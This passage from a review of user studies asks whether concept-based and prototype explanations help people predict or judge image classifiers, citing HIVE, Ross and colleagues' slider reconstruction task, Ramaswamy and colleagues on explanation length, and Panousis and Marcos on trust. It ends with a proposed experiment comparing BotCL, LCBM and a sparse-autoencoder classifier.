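People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet had the largest gap between how often people believed right predictions and how often they believed wrong ones, but someone who saw equal numbers of each would judge only about 60% of them correctly. When people had to choose among four classes and the classifier's prediction was wrong, their accuracy with Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, about the same as guessing.

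The prototype results are relevant to BotCL and LCBM because these models also compare image features with learned vectors. Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how similar each matched pair of image parts looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between people's ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06. A person may agree that two patches match while the model is responding to something else in them.

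*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for having people give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, because such ratings tend to be unreliable. It also objects that people saw the prototypes separated by class and without activation values, although many part-prototype models don't work that way. Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because the full versions overwhelmed people in pilot studies. The results may therefore understate what a trained user could learn from ProtoPNet, but they are a good reason for caution about how much people with little training would learn.

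### Controlling the latent variables

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test of whether people can interpret the latent variables themselves. A person sees two images and a set of sliders, one for each latent variable. Moving a slider changes the first image through the decoder, and the goal is to make it match the second. Someone who works out that one slider controls size and another horizontal position can finish quickly, without having to try the sliders more or less at random.

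The researchers compared a model whose variables were the true factors, such as shape and size, with an ordinary autoencoder, whose variables mix those factors. Ninety people took part in the experiments on artificial data, with 15 for each combination of task and dataset. On simple images of shapes, participants completed 75% of the puzzles with the true factors, 51% with a variational autoencoder (the standard model trained with the ELBO), and 15% with the ordinary autoencoder.

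Ross and colleagues also tried an easier task, closer to a recognition test. People saw example images for one variable and judged whether its value in a new image was low, medium or high. Accuracy on this task did not reliably distinguish the models. On a dataset of curves, people were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. In interviews, participants said they matched pictures by eye without trying to work out what the variable meant.

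This is the clearest evidence that people can answer questions about single concepts without understanding the model. But it concerns the decoder, and someone who had mastered every slider would still need to learn how a classifier weighs the variables. The task would suit BotCL's digits, but LCBM's decoder can't produce photographs well enough for it.

### How many concepts people will accept

In *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested explanations of different lengths on 125 people in four groups. In three of the groups, people marked which of 8, 16 or 32 named concepts appeared in a photograph of a scene. A computer used their marks to update the scores of four classes, and they chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example photographs for each class instead of concepts.

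| Explanation | Time per image | Concepts in the image that people found | Accuracy in predicting the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, accuracy is how often the class with the highest score, given the concepts each person marked, matched the classifier's output. The researchers used only photographs for which correct marks would lead to the right class, so perfect recognition would have given 100%. People scored less than two-thirds of that because they missed concepts or marked ones that weren't there, even though every concept had an ordinary name such as "bed" or "chair". They scored only three to five points higher than people who had just looked at example photographs. Unnamed concepts would probably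 be harder, because people would also have to work out what each one meant.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then showed people how well explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts accounted for the classifier's predictions, and asked which they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. The paper recommends keeping explanations under 32 concepts.

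That number is a rough guide, because people chose from five fixed options and had just worked with explanations in which they had to check every concept by hand. LCBM stays within it for Tiny ImageNet, with 30 concepts, but exceeds it for birds, with 112. For a large dictionary, it is fairer to count only the concepts active in one image. Schrodi and colleagues used 42 per image for ImageNet, which is slightly too many, although a person might read only the few with the largest contributions.

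### Trust in a list of active concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026) asked whether people trust explanations more when the active concepts are really in the picture. Fifty people each judged 30 bird images. For each image, they saw up to 70 concepts that a model had marked as active, with each concept's contribution for or against the predicted class. They then rated how likely the model was to have classified the image correctly, from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). A model's trust score is its average rating.

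Trust had a correlation of 0.975 with Clarity, which combines accuracy, sparsity and concept precision, and 0.940 with concept precision alone. The study used 100 images and 800 pairs of an image and a model's list of concepts, so these correlations come from only eight models. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.940 runs from about 0.70 to 0.99, so the data can't show that Clarity predicts trust better than concept precision does.

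Much of the correlation may also come from one difference between the models. Those trained on human concept labels had an average trust score of 0.79, while those that took their concept scores from CLIP averaged −0.03. The first group also had much higher Clarity, 0.56 against 0.25. Any measure that separated the two groups would correlate strongly with trust, even if it could not rank the models within each group.

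Panousis and Marcos found that sparsity, the share of inactive concepts, had no detectable effect on trust once they took Clarity into account. But sparsity is part of Clarity, and eight models are too few to separate their effects, so this doesn't overturn the preference for short explanations that Ramaswamy and colleagues found earlier.

People can also trust a model without being able to tell when it is wrong. If a model classified 77% of images correctly and its explanations always convinced people to answer "almost sure it's right", its trust score would be 2, the maximum, but people would miss every mistake. Panousis and Marcos report average trust, not how often people's judgments were right. More accurate models tended to receive less trust (a correlation of −0.47), although with only eight models this could be chance. Averaging the ratings separately for right and wrong classifications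 would show whether precise concepts help people notice errors or only make the model look reliable.

### A test for discovered yes-or-no concepts

In the user studies of BotCL and LCBM, participants had to recognise concepts but not predict the classifier's output. Colin and colleagues' study design would adapt well to these models, with Tiny ImageNet as the dataset.

The researchers would train BotCL, LCBM and a classifier based on a sparse autoencoder on the same backbone, then choose several pairs of classes that each model often confuses. Half of the images would be ones the model got wrong, so that participants couldn't predict its output just by recognising the animals or objects. Participants would first study images alongside the model's output, its active concepts and each concept's weight. They would see examples of each concept from its whole range of activation, not just the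 top seven images. They would then predict the model's output for new images without seeing any explanation.

Each classifier needs its own group of people who see no explanations, because some classifiers are easier to predict than others. It also needs a control group that sees explanations from the wrong images, to show whether people benefit from the concepts or just from studying the pictures more closely. Individual accuracies in VisionLogic's husky task had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. With that much variation, a study needs about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Nine groups would take 567 people, a similar number to the earlier studies.

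Afterwards, the same people would answer intruder questions about the concepts they had studied. If those who did well on these questions predicted the classifier's outputs no better than the rest, recognition tests would be a poor substitute for forward simulation. In a final task, borrowed from HIVE, people would judge individual predictions with the explanations visible, and their judgements would be scored separately for the classifier's right and wrong predictions.

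The results would bear on the four views in different ways:

- For the view that yes-or-no concepts are enough, BotCL's concepts would have to raise accuracy above both comparison groups when people see only "present" or "absent" and the fixed weights.
- For the view that each concept needs a vector, LCBM's concepts would have to help at least as much as BotCL's, even though their weights change from image to image. If people recognised LCBM's concepts more easily but predicted its output less well, the vectors would probably be carrying reasons that people can't see.
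- For the view that favours large dictionaries, the benefit would have to extend to test images whose main concepts never appeared in the training images. Otherwise people would be learning a few concepts by heart, and the next photograph might bring others.
- For the view that data can't determine the concepts, the researchers would retrain each model with several random seeds and repeat the test. A utility of 1.3 with one seed and 0.9 with another would make the sceptics' objection a practical problem. Similar scores across seeds would suggest that different concept sets can be equally useful to people.
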